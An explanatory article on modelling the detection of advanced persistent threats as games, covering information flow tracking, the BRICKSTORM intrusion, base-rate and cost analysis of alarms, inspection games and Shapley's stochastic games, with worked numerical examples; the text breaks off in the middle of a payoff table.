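# Modelling the detection of advanced persistent threats as a nonzero-sum dynamic game with asymmetric information

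## The attack, the defence and the language of games

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a targeted intrusion in which the attacker proceeds in stages and tries to stay unnoticed for weeks or months. The term also refers to the group behind the intrusion, usually a well-funded one targeting a particular organisation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds in its glossary that such an adversary adapts to the defender's efforts to resist it.

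If a defender always searches the same places, the intruder learns to avoid them, so a search plan has to allow for the intruder's reaction. Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on each other in this way. Since about 2018, researchers at the University of Washington and their collaborators have modelled a defence called dynamic information flow tracking (DIFT) as a game between a defender and an intruder. The game is dynamic because moves follow one another, and nonzero-sum because one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. It has asymmetric information because each side sees things that the other does not.

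### The stages of an intrusion

*Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2020) divides an attack into six stages. The intruder gathers information about the network and its defences (reconnaissance), gets in by exploiting a flaw or tricking an employee (initial compromise), and opens a channel to a command server outside (foothold). It then moves from machine to machine (lateral movement) and acquires the privileges it needs to access sensitive data (reaching the target). Finally, it removes its traces, such as by deleting logs (clean-up).

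Real intrusions are less orderly. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a joint report by the US agencies CISA and NSA and Canada's Cyber Centre, describes one by intruders the agencies believe were sponsored by the Chinese state. On 11 April 2024 the intruders used a web shell, a planted script that runs commands sent from outside, on the victim's web server. The same day they used a service account's credentials to reach a domain controller, a server that checks logins, and copied its account database. On 12 April they moved to a second domain controller, deeper in the network. From its account database they got the credentials of an outside IT provider, which they used to get into vCenter, the console that manages the organisation's virtual machines. There they installed BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that reinstalls or restarts itself if disrupted. They also took cryptographic keys from a server that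 handles single sign-on. They kept their access until at least 3 September 2025, almost seventeen months after the first recorded activity.

This account lacks the first two stages because the incident data do not show how the intruders got to the web server or when they planted the script. The lasting backdoor came after the lateral movement, whereas the six-stage scheme puts the foothold before it. Clean-up is easier to see in other intrusions with the same malware, which *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes from the files of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. In several of them, the intruders had removed the backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backup images. In one, the intruders adapted, in NIST's sense, by installing a fresh copy after the victim had begun its investigation, with a timer that kept the copy silent until a date months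 ahead.

Estimates of how long intruders stay unnoticed depend a lot on which intrusions are counted. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for all the firm's investigations in 2025, up from 11 the year before. But this includes ransomware, where the attacker often announces itself. For espionage the median was 122 days, and for cases involving BRICKSTORM the average was 393. These longer figures are the relevant ones for APTs, though they leave out undiscovered intrusions. Both exceed the standard 90 days for which logs are kept, so the record of the entry has usually gone by the time anyone looks for it.

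### How flow tracking works

DIFT marks data from suspicious sources, follows it through the system and inspects some of it. *Secure Program Execution via Dynamic Information Flow Tracking*, by Suh, Lee and colleagues (2004), describes an early design that protected single programs. They reasoned that programs contain too many kinds of flaw to block each one, but that an attacker has only a few ways to take control of a program. So the operating system tags input from untrusted channels, the processor tags whatever it computes from tagged input, and a check follows when the program is about to use tagged data in a dangerous way.

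Suppose a program reads a line of text longer than the 256 bytes set aside for it. The extra bytes overwrite neighbouring memory, including the address to which the program will jump when the current function ends. These bytes came from a file and carry a tag, so when the program is about to jump to the overwritten address, the processor detects the tag and hands over to software that checks whether the use is legitimate.

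Against APTs the same idea works on a whole system, and Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues (2018), in *A Game Theoretic Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking*, set out its three parts:

- Tag sources are the channels whose data the system treats as suspicious, such as a network interface, a keyboard or a hard disk.
- Propagation rules determine how tags spread. When a tagged flow mixes with an untagged one, the result carries a tag. Some systems follow only data that a program copies or computes from tagged data (explicit flows). Others also follow the influence that a tagged value has when it decides which branch of a program runs (implicit flows).
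- Traps are the places where the defender inspects a tagged flow. The inspection looks up where the flow started and what path it took, compares this with security rules, and either lets the flow continue or stops it.

A tag therefore marks a flow only as suspicious. Most tagged flows may well be benign, and the more channels the defender tags, the more benign flows get tagged, which causes false alarms and slows the system down. With too few tag sources, malicious flows pass untagged. Tags also accumulate unless something removes them, for example from flows that have passed every security rule.

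### Why the defender cannot inspect everything

Published figures for the overhead of tracking vary widely. Suh and colleagues' hardware design slowed programs by 1.1% on average. *Anota* (2025), a tool that tags variables inside the Python interpreter, adds about 10% even when it tags every variable. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Rain*, put the usual slowdown from tracking every machine instruction in software at 10 to 20 times, and the best case at 2.7 times. *Mystra* (2026) cites an overhead of 36.7 times for implicit flows. Much of the spread comes from the level at which a system follows data, so the figures don't really conflict, but the fine-grained tracking that can settle where a piece of data went has a high overhead.

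Ji and colleagues' system, RAIN, splits the work into two stages. While the computer runs, RAIN records only system calls (a program's requests to the operating system, such as reading a file), which added 3.22% overhead on a standard benchmark. After something suspicious turns up, it replays the recorded execution with full tracking, but only for processes connected to the suspicious event. On average, this left out more than 90% of processes. The test data for the flow-tracking games also come from RAIN.

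The other bottleneck is the number of alerts people can handle. *Cutting the Fuse* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical company's security centre may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, more than 51% of them considered false. From their own experience, Wu, Qiao and colleagues estimate that a team of ten can handle about 300 of the thousands that arrive each day. That is about one alert in eight, though the calculation is rough because the two figures have different origins.

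An inspection can also give the wrong answer. The false-negative rate (FN) is the probability that it classifies a malicious flow as benign, and the false-positive rate (FP) is the probability that it classifies a benign flow as malicious. If FN is 0.2, a defender who inspects the right flow still misses the intruder one time in five. Both errors arise because experts write the security rules in advance, based on past attacks and their knowledge of normal behaviour. Moothedath and colleagues note that such rules can check accurately for the memory overflow described above, but not for attacks on web applications.

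### An information-flow graph in six nodes

The games take place on an information-flow graph, a directed graph whose nodes are processes, files and other objects and whose edges are recorded flows between them. Elsewhere, security researchers usually call this a provenance graph. *PIDSMaker* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) describes how a system builds one from its audit logs, with each edge typically carrying a time and the kind of operation (read, write, execute). In production, these graphs can grow to millions of nodes and edges.

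A small one is enough to see the difficulty. Ji and colleagues tell of a finance manager whose Firefox browser has an add-on for transferring files. Attackers compromise the site that distributes the add-on, and the next update contains a backdoor. The graph has six nodes: the distribution site, the browser, three sensitive files and a site that the attackers control. Its edges, drawn in the direction in which data travels, are these:

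- distribution site → browser (the tampered update arrives)
- file 1 → browser, file 2 → browser, file 3 → browser (the browser reads all three)
- browser → attackers' site (the browser sends something out)

(Ji and colleagues draw the reading edges the other way round, from the browser to the files, because their edges record what depends on what. The games need the direction of flow.)

If the defender tags whatever comes from the distribution site, the tag spreads to the browser and then to everything the browser sends, including the manager's ordinary transfers to colleagues. The defender cannot tell from the log which file leaked, or whether any did. *LODESTONE* (2026), a system for investigating attacks, has the same limit by design. Its graph records operations on files but not their contents, and the event behind an alert gives investigators a starting point but does not establish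 that an attack took place. Only an inspection, here a resource-intensive replay of the browser, can determine which file leaked, if any.

In the game, some nodes are entry points and others are destinations, and the intruder has to travel along edges from an entry point to a destination. In this graph the distribution site is the entry point and the attackers' site is the destination. The only path between them runs through the browser, so every attack must pass a trap placed there. In a graph with many paths, the defender would look for a minimum cut, the set of nodes that covers every path using the fewest resources.

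### Players, strategies and equilibrium

The players are the defender and the intruder. A strategy is a rule a player uses to choose an action at every step, such as "inspect every tagged flow that arrives at the vCenter console". A payoff is how good the outcome is for one player, expressed as a number, for instance 2 for an intruder who reaches the console undetected.

Suppose an intruder on a web server, like the one in the BRICKSTORM case, can attack either the console, worth 2 to it, or the key server, worth 1. The defender can inspect one of the two, without error. If the defender inspects the intruder's target, both players get 0. Otherwise the intruder gains the target's value and the defender loses the same amount.

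A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. If the defender always inspects the console, the intruder's best response is to attack the key server. The defender should then switch to inspecting the key server, the intruder should switch to the console, and the cycle repeats, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

Randomising breaks the circle. A mixed strategy chooses among actions with set probabilities, as when a guard varies the rounds. Let the defender inspect the console with probability $q$. The intruder then expects $2(1-q)$ from the console and $q$ from the key server, and these are equal when $q = 2/3$. Let the intruder go for the console with probability $p$. The defender expects to lose $1-p$ by inspecting the console and $2p$ by inspecting the key server, which are equal when $p = 1/3$. With these probabilities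 neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Such a pair, in which each strategy is a best response to the other, is a Nash equilibrium. Writing $p_D$ and $p_A$ for the strategies of defender and attacker and $BR$ for the set of best responses, the condition is

$$p_D \in BR(p_A) \quad \text{and} \quad p_A \in BR(p_D).$$

The intruder attacks the more valuable target less often because the defender watches it more. An equilibrium is not a forecast, because a real intruder who misjudges the probabilities will behave differently, and another defence may do better against that intruder.

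### Gains and losses that do not cancel

The example so far is zero-sum because whatever the intruder gains, the defender loses. This changes if inspecting the console costs the defender 0.5 while inspecting the key server remains free. The intruder's payoffs are the same, so $q$ stays at $2/3$. The defender's expected loss is now $1-p+0.5$ from inspecting the console and $2p$ from inspecting the key server, and the two are equal at $p = 1/2$. The defender still inspects, because the average loss is 1 with inspection and 1.5 without it. The inspection cost therefore raises the share of attacks on the console from a third to a half. Leaving it out of the analysis would, in this case, give the right strategy for the defender but the wrong one for the intruder.

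Security is usually nonzero-sum for this reason. Defence takes up analysts' time and slows machines, and the intruder does not profit from either. Moothedath and colleagues gave unequal resource costs as their reason for using a nonzero-sum game in 2018, and *CyGym* (2025), a simulator for attack and defence on networks, treats nonzero-sum aims together with asymmetric information as the realistic setting. Zero-sum models are still used. *A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies* (2025) lists several among earlier work, including one where the attacker tries to maximise the spread of a worm and the defender to minimise it. Zero-sum models have a mathematical advantage, since all equilibria of a finite two-player zero-sum game give a given player the same expected payoff. A nonzero-sum game can have several equilibria with different payoffs for the defender, in which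 case the optimal defence may not be well defined.

### What each side knows

Game theorists distinguish imperfect information from incomplete information. Under imperfect information, a player has not seen some earlier move. For example, the defender does not know whether the intruder went for the console or the key server. Under incomplete information, a player does not know some part of the game itself, such as the opponent's type or payoffs, or the relevant probabilities. A defender has incomplete information if it cannot tell whether the intruder is a spy or a thief, and so does not know what the keys are worth to the intruder. The standard treatment goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), a game of APTs and insiders, cites his work. In Harsanyi's approach, chance first draws each player's type from a known distribution, and only that player sees the result. This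 turns incomplete information into imperfect information about an opening move by chance.

The line between imperfect and incomplete information therefore depends partly on how the game is described. In the 2020 game, the defender knows that exactly one of the tagged flows is malicious but not which one. Moothedath and colleagues class this as imperfect information, though one could equally call it an unknown type. Unknown error rates are a clearer case of incomplete information. Sahabandu's 2023 dissertation, *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Detecting Advanced Persistent Threats*, includes later models in which FN and FP are unknown and an algorithm has to learn good strategies without them.

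Typically the intruder knows which activity is its own, and the defender knows where it inspects. In the 2018 game, both players know the whole graph. The intruder also knows which stage its attack has reached, and therefore which nodes it is targeting, while the defender knows the tags, the traps and the security rules in force. In the 2020 game, both players see where every tagged flow is at each moment. The intruder also knows the tag sources and propagation rules, but not the traps, because these arise while the system runs.

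These assumptions credit both sides with more information than they usually have. An intruder will rarely see every tagged flow in someone else's system. The BRICKSTORM intruders favoured network appliances that security teams often do not monitor and leave out of central logging, so part of their route might never have appeared in the defender's graph. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) assumes that the defender has only limited information about the intruder's position and progress. It compares three cases for the intruder: full knowledge of the defender's strategy, no knowledge of it, and accurate probabilities for what the defender will do. The no-knowledge case, at least, would be a poor description of the group that planted a delayed backdoor during its victim's investigation, because that group was watching the defence closely.

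## Before dynamic games: error rates, costs and one-shot inspection games

The simplest analyses of detection leave out the intruder's choices. The analyst takes the rate of attack as given, then calculates how often the detector errs and what those errors cost. This approach is surprisingly useful, and a game model has to improve on it to justify the extra complexity.

### How often an alarm is real

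Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that logs about a million audit records a day. Suppose it suffers two intrusions a day and each leaves traces in ten records. Then 20 records in a million are malicious, a base rate of $\pi = 2 \times 10^{-5}$. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

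$$P(\text{intrusion} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi(1-FN)}{\pi(1-FN) + (1-\pi)FP}.$$

The numerator is the rate of true alarms and the denominator is the rate of all alarms. If the detector catches every intrusion ($FN = 0$) and raises a false alarm on one benign record in 100,000, the ratio is about 67%, so a third of the alarms are still false. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers the ratio to 58%, whereas raising FP to one in 1,000 while still catching every intrusion lowers it to 2%. The false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate because benign records outnumber malicious ones by about 50,000 to one. The fallacy in Axelsson's title is the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy without considering how rare the thing it tests for is.

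Axelsson found no computer security experiments on how many false alarms people will tolerate, and relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. Axelsson then compared the required error rates with published tests. Detectors that flag unusual behaviour had false-positive rates several orders of magnitude too high. The best detector that matched known attack patterns came close to the target, but detection rates in that test fell sharply for new attacks.

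The same arithmetic applies to tagged flows. If one tagged flow in 1,000 is malicious, and inspection has $FN = 0.2$ and $FP = 0.01$, a flow that fails inspection has only a 7% chance of being malicious. Tagging helps because it raises the base rate among the flows that the defender considers, but the base rate would have to rise a lot for a failed inspection to be strong evidence that a flow is malicious.

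Axelsson presents the inputs as assumptions. The assumption that an intrusion leaves traces in only ten records fits an APT worst. Axelsson concedes that someone posing as a legitimate user could leave traces in many more. An intruder who stays for months probably does, and the defender needs to recognise only some of those traces.

### Choosing a setting by its cost

A low share of real alarms is not in itself a reason to ignore alarms, because a missed intrusion may cost far more than a wasted investigation. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, build this into a method that they first published in 2001. They start from the detector's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots its detection rate against its false-positive rate. A more sensitive setting catches more intrusions and raises more false alarms, so each setting is one point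 on the curve. Let $C$ be the cost of missing an intrusion divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm. A defender who responds to every alarm, and only to alarms, then has an expected cost per session of

$$(1-\pi)FP + C\,\pi\,FN,$$

in units of one false-alarm response. Ulvila and Gaffney apply this to a detector with five settings, modelled on one that took part in a 1998 test run for the US defence research agency DARPA. That test contained 43 attacks in 660,000 network sessions, so $\pi = 6.52 \times 10^{-5}$. They set $C$ at 500. The last two columns of the table follow from the two formulas above.

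| False positives per 100,000 benign sessions | Detection rate | Share of alarms that are real | Expected cost per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 66% | 0.0131 |
| 5 | 66% | 46% | 0.0111 |
| 7 | 68% | 39% | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 70% | 31% | 0.0099 |
| 15 | 72% | 24% | 0.0093 |

The setting with the lowest cost is the one with the largest share of false alarms. Without a detector, the defender's best option is never to respond, at a cost of 0.0326 per session. At this cost ratio, the defender should respond to an alarm whenever the probability that it is real exceeds $1/(C+1)$, or about 0.2%, so even Axelsson's alarms, with a 2% chance of being real, would warrant a response. A fixed target for false alarms is therefore the wrong way to choose a setting, though this doesn't refute Axelsson, whose concern was that people stop paying attention. Ulvila and Gaffney also reject the area under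 the ROC curve as a measure because it leaves out costs and the rate of attack.

The best policy depends heavily on the attack rate $\pi$. With the same detector and cost ratio, it is best to ignore every alarm if $\pi$ is below $6.7 \times 10^{-8}$, and to treat every session as an intrusion if $\pi$ is above 0.0071. The calculation treats $\pi$ as fixed, as it was in the DARPA test, where the organisers inserted the attacks, but a real intruder can look at the defence before deciding whether to attack.

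Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, object that the whole approach, which they call decision-theoretic, relies on the assumption that the detector's setting does not influence what hackers do.

### A detection game solved in full

A small game shows what changes when the attacker responds. The two sides choose at the same time. A successful attack gives the attacker +10 and the defender −10, while a detected attack gives the attacker −10 and the defender +10. If there is no attack, the attacker gets 0. Inspection reduces the defender's payoff by 5 whether or not there is an attack, and its error rates are $FN = 0.2$ and $FP = 0$.

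If the defender inspects an attack, it catches the attacker with probability 0.8. The attacker's expected payoff is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 10 = -6$, and the defender's is $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 - 5 = 1$. The full table is:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | defender 1, attacker −6 | defender −5, attacker 0 |
| **Do not inspect** | defender −10, attacker 10 | defender 0, attacker 0 |

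As with the console and the key server, no pair of fixed choices is stable, so both sides randomise. Let the defender inspect with probability $x$ and the attacker attack with probability $y$. The attacker is indifferent between attacking and staying away when

$$-6x + 10(1-x) = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad x = \tfrac{10}{16} = 0.625.$$

The defender is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when

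$$y - 5(1-y) = -10y, \quad \text{so} \quad y = \tfrac{5}{16} = 0.3125.$$

In this equilibrium the attacker gets 0 on average and the defender −3.125.

The attacker's payoffs alone determine the defender's inspection rate, and the defender's payoffs alone determine the rate of attack, because a player randomises only when both of its options are worth the same to it. The attacker's options are worth the same at only one inspection rate, which depends on the attacker's own gains and losses. Raising the inspection cost from 5 to 8 therefore changes only the rate of attack, which rises from 0.3125 to 0.5. If instead the defender's payoffs stay the same and a successful attack is worth 20 to the attacker, the defender has to inspect with probability $20/24$, or about 0.83, and the rate of attack stays at 0.3125.

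Detection errors also change the result. Suppose $FP = 0.1$ and each false alarm costs the defender 10. Inspecting when there is no attack now costs 6 on average, and the rate of attack rises to $6/17$, or about 35%, because inspection is worthwhile only if attacks are more frequent. A high FN is worse, because above 0.5 an attacker expects to gain even if inspection is certain, so no inspection rate deters it.

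With no false positives, the equilibrium attack rate is the cost of an inspection divided by what the inspection saves on average when there is an attack. Here that is $5/16$, or about 31%, far above Axelsson's 2 in 100,000. To get Axelsson's rate, the inspection cost would have to fall from 5 to 0.00032, which is plausible for an automatic check of a single audit record. The two rates therefore differ mainly in what counts as one opportunity to attack.

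Suppose instead that the defender treats the attack rate as fixed. If it estimates the rate at 20%, inspecting yields −3.8 and not inspecting yields −2, so it never inspects. Once the attacker notices, it attacks every time and the defender gets −10. If the defender estimates 40%, it inspects every time, the attacker stays away, and the defender keeps getting −5 from inspections that find no attacks. Both results are worse than −3.125.

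Cavusoglu and Raghunathan report a similar pattern for detector settings. Firms usually have lower costs with game theory, because decision theory often makes the detector too sensitive or not sensitive enough. But decision theory does as well or better when the two methods give sufficiently close settings. They also point out that the attacker's utilities are hard to estimate, whereas an attack rate is easier to obtain. Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, reply that decision analysis can handle strategic interaction just as well in many settings, and prove equivalence results for them. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the analyst lets the attack rate depend on the defence or uses a fixed $\pi$.

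### Tickets, treaties and commitment

Inspection games are much older than network security. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied how an inspector with a limited number of inspections should check compliance with a treaty. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, survey the field that grew from this work and treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which someone wants the test to fail.

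*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives an example from Munich's public transport. Let the fare be $f$, the fine $b$, and the cost of checking one passenger $e$, with $e$ less than $b$. A passenger is indifferent between paying and dodging the fare when the probability of a check is $f/b$. The transport association is indifferent between checking and not checking when a share $e/b$ of passengers dodge. At a fare of 2 and a fine of 40, it should check one passenger in 20 for any $e$ below $b$.

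Munich's figures roughly matched the first formula. Under the second, fines should just cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the check, and that inspectors did not allow enough for differences in when and how often passengers travel. Early recognition would be a worse problem with an APT group that watches the defender's traps.

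In Avenhaus's model of arms control, verifying a state that obeys the treaty can only produce false alarms, which leave the inspector worse off. The inspector would therefore rather not verify a compliant state, but the state would rather cheat if it isn't verified, so the equilibrium involves some cheating. The inspector can prevent this by announcing a credible commitment to always verify, at a false-alarm rate just high enough to deter cheating. Maschler's *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (1966) had already solved a nonzero-sum game in which the inspector may announce its probabilities in advance.

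A network defender can also benefit from committing to an inspection rate. If the solved game is changed so that the defender loses 20 from an undetected attack, then without commitment the attack rate is $5/24$, or about 21%, and the defender's average payoff is −4.17. If the defender can commit to inspecting with probability slightly above 0.625, the attacker stays away and the defender loses only about 3.13, all of it from inspections. However, the attacker has to believe the commitment, and the defender has to keep funding inspections through long periods without attacks.

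In the solved game, the defender gets +10 for catching an attack and 0 if nobody attacks, so it would rather catch an attacker than not be attacked. Under Avenhaus's payoffs, the inspector takes a loss even when it detects a violation, which is more realistic for most organisations.

### When a detector makes things worse

In practice, defenders follow up signals from a detector rather than choosing at random which activity to inspect. Alpcan and Başar built games around such signals in the early 2000s. Alpcan describes one as a nonzero-sum game between attacker and detection system in which a network of sensors provides the input, with closed-form equilibria for particular subgames. Hammar (2021), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Intrusion Detection in Access Control Systems*, outlines their 2004 work, which adds a version where the players choose from a continuous range of actions.

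Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2002), in *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*, study what such a detector is worth to a firm. In their model, the firm can manually check a user's logs, at a cost, and recovers part of the damage if it finds an intrusion. They solve the game with and without a detector and compare the firm's losses. In most cases the detector reduces the losses or leaves them unchanged, but in some it raises them.

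The solved game shows how this can happen when the defender gains a detector that raises an alarm on 90% of attacks and 10% of benign activity. In the new equilibrium, the defender inspects about 69% of alarms and nothing else. The chance that it inspects a given attack is still $0.9 \times 0.694 \approx 0.625$, because that probability makes the attacker indifferent. But the rate of attack falls from 31% to under 5%, and the defender's average payoff rises from −3.125 to −0.48. An attack is much more likely once an alarm has sounded, so inspecting alarms is worthwhile even when the overall rate of attack is low.

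Suppose instead that the detector flags only 55% of attacks, again with 10% false alarms. Deterring the attacker requires inspecting 62.5% of attacks, so the defender must inspect some activity that raised no alarm as well as every alarm. Because an attack is somewhat less likely when there is no alarm, the defender will inspect this activity only if attacks are common. The attack rate rises to 48%. With these payoffs the defender is still better off with the detector, because it earns a reward for each attacker it catches. If catching an attacker only prevents the loss (a payoff of 0 instead of +10), the detector raises the attack rate from 62.5% to 77% and lowers the defender's average payoff from −6.25 to −6.54, so the defender would be better off without it even if it were free.

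*The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (2005) states the general condition that a detector has positive value only if its detection rate exceeds a threshold, which depends on the hacker's benefits and costs (62.5% in the example). The gain comes from deterrence, since the proportion of intrusions the firm detects stays the same. A firm that accounts for the hackers' response when it configures its detector is never worse off for having one. The firm is again choosing a point on the ROC curve, but it now has to consider how its choice affects the attack rate, because the setting that seems to have the lowest expected cost at the current rate may lead to more attacks later.

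### Not knowing who the other side is

In the models so far, the defender knows that it faces an attacker. In *A Bayesian Game Approach for Intrusion Detection in Wireless Ad Hoc Networks* (2006), Yu Liu, Cristina Comaniciu and Hong Man instead model a node in a wireless network whose neighbour may be regular or malicious. The neighbour knows its own type, but the defending node knows only the probability $\mu$ that the neighbour is malicious, so the game has incomplete information in Harsanyi's sense.

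Suppose that, in the solved game, a regular neighbour never attacks and a malicious one attacks with probability $y$. The defender faces an overall attack rate of $\mu y$ and is indifferent when $\mu y = 0.3125$. If half of all neighbours are malicious ($\mu = 0.5$), the malicious ones attack with probability 0.625. The defender inspects at the same rate as before because the malicious neighbour's payoffs are unchanged.

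If $\mu$ is below 0.3125, the indifference condition cannot hold, because inspecting would increase the defender's average loss even if every malicious neighbour attacked. So the defender never inspects and the malicious neighbours always attack. At $\mu = 0.2$ the defender's average loss is 2, compared with 3.8 if it always inspected. This is the base-rate problem in equilibrium, where attackers who are rare enough can attack freely because looking for them isn't worthwhile. A good signal lowers the threshold. With the detector that catches 90% of attacks, inspecting alarms becomes worthwhile once $\mu$ exceeds about 0.05.

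### What a single round leaves out

In all the games solved so far, the attacker makes one choice and the defender gets one chance to respond. An APT unfolds over months, and the intruder's position matters as much as its presence. In a single day, the BRICKSTORM intruders moved from a web server to a domain controller and obtained its account database. A one-shot game counts both positions as "attack", with the same payoff if the defender detects it. Ulvila and Gaffney similarly say that their analysis covers an evolving attack "only implicitly", with the cost of a miss being an average over all the damage an intruder may do before someone stops it.

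Inspection games did deal with repetition early on. In Dresher's game the inspector has $m$ inspections to spread over $n$ periods. The other side commits at most one violation and can see when an inspection takes place. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a more general version as a chain of 2×2 games. If a successful violation gains the violator 1 and detection costs it 1, the inspector should inspect in the current period with probability

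$$\frac{s(n-1,m-1)}{s(n,m)}, \quad \text{where} \quad s(n,m) = \sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{n}{i},$$

as long as $n > m > 0$. With one inspection for three nights, this is 1/4 on the first night and, if the inspection is still unused, 1/3 on the second. On the third night the inspector uses it for certain. Across all three nights, the chance that the inspection falls on the last one is a half. Using the inspection early is dangerous because the violator sees it and can then act without risk. Against this schedule, the violator expects to gain 1/2 whether it acts on the first night or the second.

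Von Stengel lets the violator act several times, with a different reward each time, until the inspector catches it. In one example, the violator steals nuclear material over several nights, and the last theft is worth the most because it completes a bomb. The inspector learns nothing about thefts on nights without an inspection, but this asymmetric information doesn't affect its best schedule, which depends only on the number of nights and inspections left. This result relies on the inspector catching every theft on the nights it inspects. Rothenstein and Zamir's *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* allows for both false alarms and missed violations, and makes the inspector's loss grow with the time between the violation and its detection. This is closer to an intruder who does more damage the longer it stays.

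In these games, the inspector chooses only when to look, because the violator does not move between locations. An intruder on an information-flow graph may pass several traps, and each is another chance to detect it. Ulvila and Gaffney show that adding a second, independent copy of their detector reduces the share of attacks missed from 28% to about 8%, the share that both copies miss, and the expected cost per session from 0.009 to less than 0.003.

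But more chances to detect an attack can also cost the defender more. In the solved game, the defender needs to detect half of all attacks to deter the attacker. With one trap that every attack must pass, this takes an inspection probability of 0.625 and costs 3.1 per benign flow. With three traps in a row, it takes a probability of 0.26 at each, but a benign flow that passes all three costs 3.9. So one trap costs less if the graph has a node that every attack must pass. The calculation also assumes that the three inspections err independently. If a security rule clears a malicious flow at the first trap because it doesn't cover that kind of attack, it will probably clear the flow at the other two.

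## Stochastic games and takeover games reach network security, from 2001

In a stochastic game, each round has a state, such as which machines the intruder controls. The state determines what the players can do and gain, and their actions affect which state comes next. Von Stengel's game of thefts is a simple example, whose state is the number of nights and inspections left. Network security researchers adopted the model in the early 2000s, using states to describe how far an attack had progressed.

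### Shapley's definition

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the model for two players with opposed interests. In the more general form used by Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, a stochastic game has these parts:

- a finite set of states $S$
- a finite set of actions for each player
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance that state $s'$ follows state $s$ when the players choose the combination of actions $a$
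- a payoff $g_i(s,a)$ to each player $i$ in each round
- a rule for combining the payoffs from all rounds

In each round, the players see the state, choose their actions at the same time and receive their payoffs. The game then moves at random to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and actions. The state therefore has to contain everything about the past that still matters.

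Sorin's *Classification and Basic Tools* describes several ways to combine the payoffs from each round. A discounted game multiplies the payoff from round $t$ by $\delta^t$, where $\delta$ is below 1. With $\delta = 0.99$ per day, a theft on day 122 (Mandiant's median for espionage) counts 29% as much as a theft on day 0. An average-payoff game uses the long-run average per round, so a single theft has no effect on the result. A total-payoff game counts the theft in full whenever it happens, but the total must converge, for example because the intrusion is certain to end.

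Shapley's original game has a positive probability of ending after every round. If this probability is always at least $c$ and no payoff exceeds $M$ in size, the expected total payoff is at most $M/c$ in size. The chance of ending has the same mathematical effect as discounting. In an intrusion, $c$ could be the chance that the defender happens to rebuild the machine that day.

A strategy may depend on the whole history of the game, but a stationary strategy depends only on the current state, so the player uses the same probabilities whenever that state recurs. Farina notes that stationary strategies are usually not optimal when the number of rounds is fixed, because the time left matters. Von Stengel's inspector raises the chance of inspection from 1/4 on the first night to 1/3 on the second. This strategy is stationary only because the state includes the number of nights left.

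### The fixed-point equation

Shapley's central idea was to reduce the long game to a set of one-round games. Let $v(s)$ be what the intruder can expect from state $s$ onwards if both sides play well. In a zero-sum game with stopping, these values satisfy

$$v(s) = \text{val}\Big[\,g(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big] \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

The bracket contains a payoff table with one entry for each combination of actions. Each entry is the immediate payoff plus the expected value of the next state. The operator val gives the value of this one-round game, which is the highest expected payoff the intruder can guarantee and the lowest to which the defender can limit the intruder.

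The earlier example of the console (worth 2) and the key server (worth 1) shows how this works once the intruder can return. If the defender catches the intruder, the game ends. Otherwise the intruder gets the target's value and, with probability 1/2, can attack again the next day. There is one state, so the equation has one unknown:

$$v = \text{val}\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2+v/2 \\ 1+v/2 & 0 \end{bmatrix} = \frac{(2+v/2)(1+v/2)}{3+v}.$$

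The rows are the intruder's choices (console, key server) and the columns are the defender's. Setting $v = 0$ on the right-hand side gives 0.667, the value of the one-day game. Substituting 0.667 for $v$ gives 0.848, and repeating the step gives 0.897, then 0.910, approaching 0.915. The defender's probability of inspecting the console falls from 0.667 in the one-day game to 0.628, because an undetected intruder has the same chance of another attack whichever target it chose, which makes the key server relatively more attractive.

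*Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) presents the proof that the iteration always converges. If no entry in a payoff table changes by more than $d$, the table's value changes by at most $d$. The game continues with probability at most $1-c$, so each iteration multiplies the largest error by at most $1-c$. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and the iteration converges to it from any starting point. Playing the optimal mixed strategy for the current state's table in every round is then optimal for the whole game.

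### Why nonzero-sum games are harder

The iteration relies on each one-round game having a single value, which a nonzero-sum game with several equilibria may not have. Suppose a defender has found an intruder and can either watch it or evict it, while the intruder can lie low or destroy data:

| | Lie low | Destroy data |
|---|---|---|
| **Watch** | defender −1, intruder 4 | defender −10, intruder 1 |
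| **Evict** | defender −3, intruder 0 | defender −6, intruder 1 |

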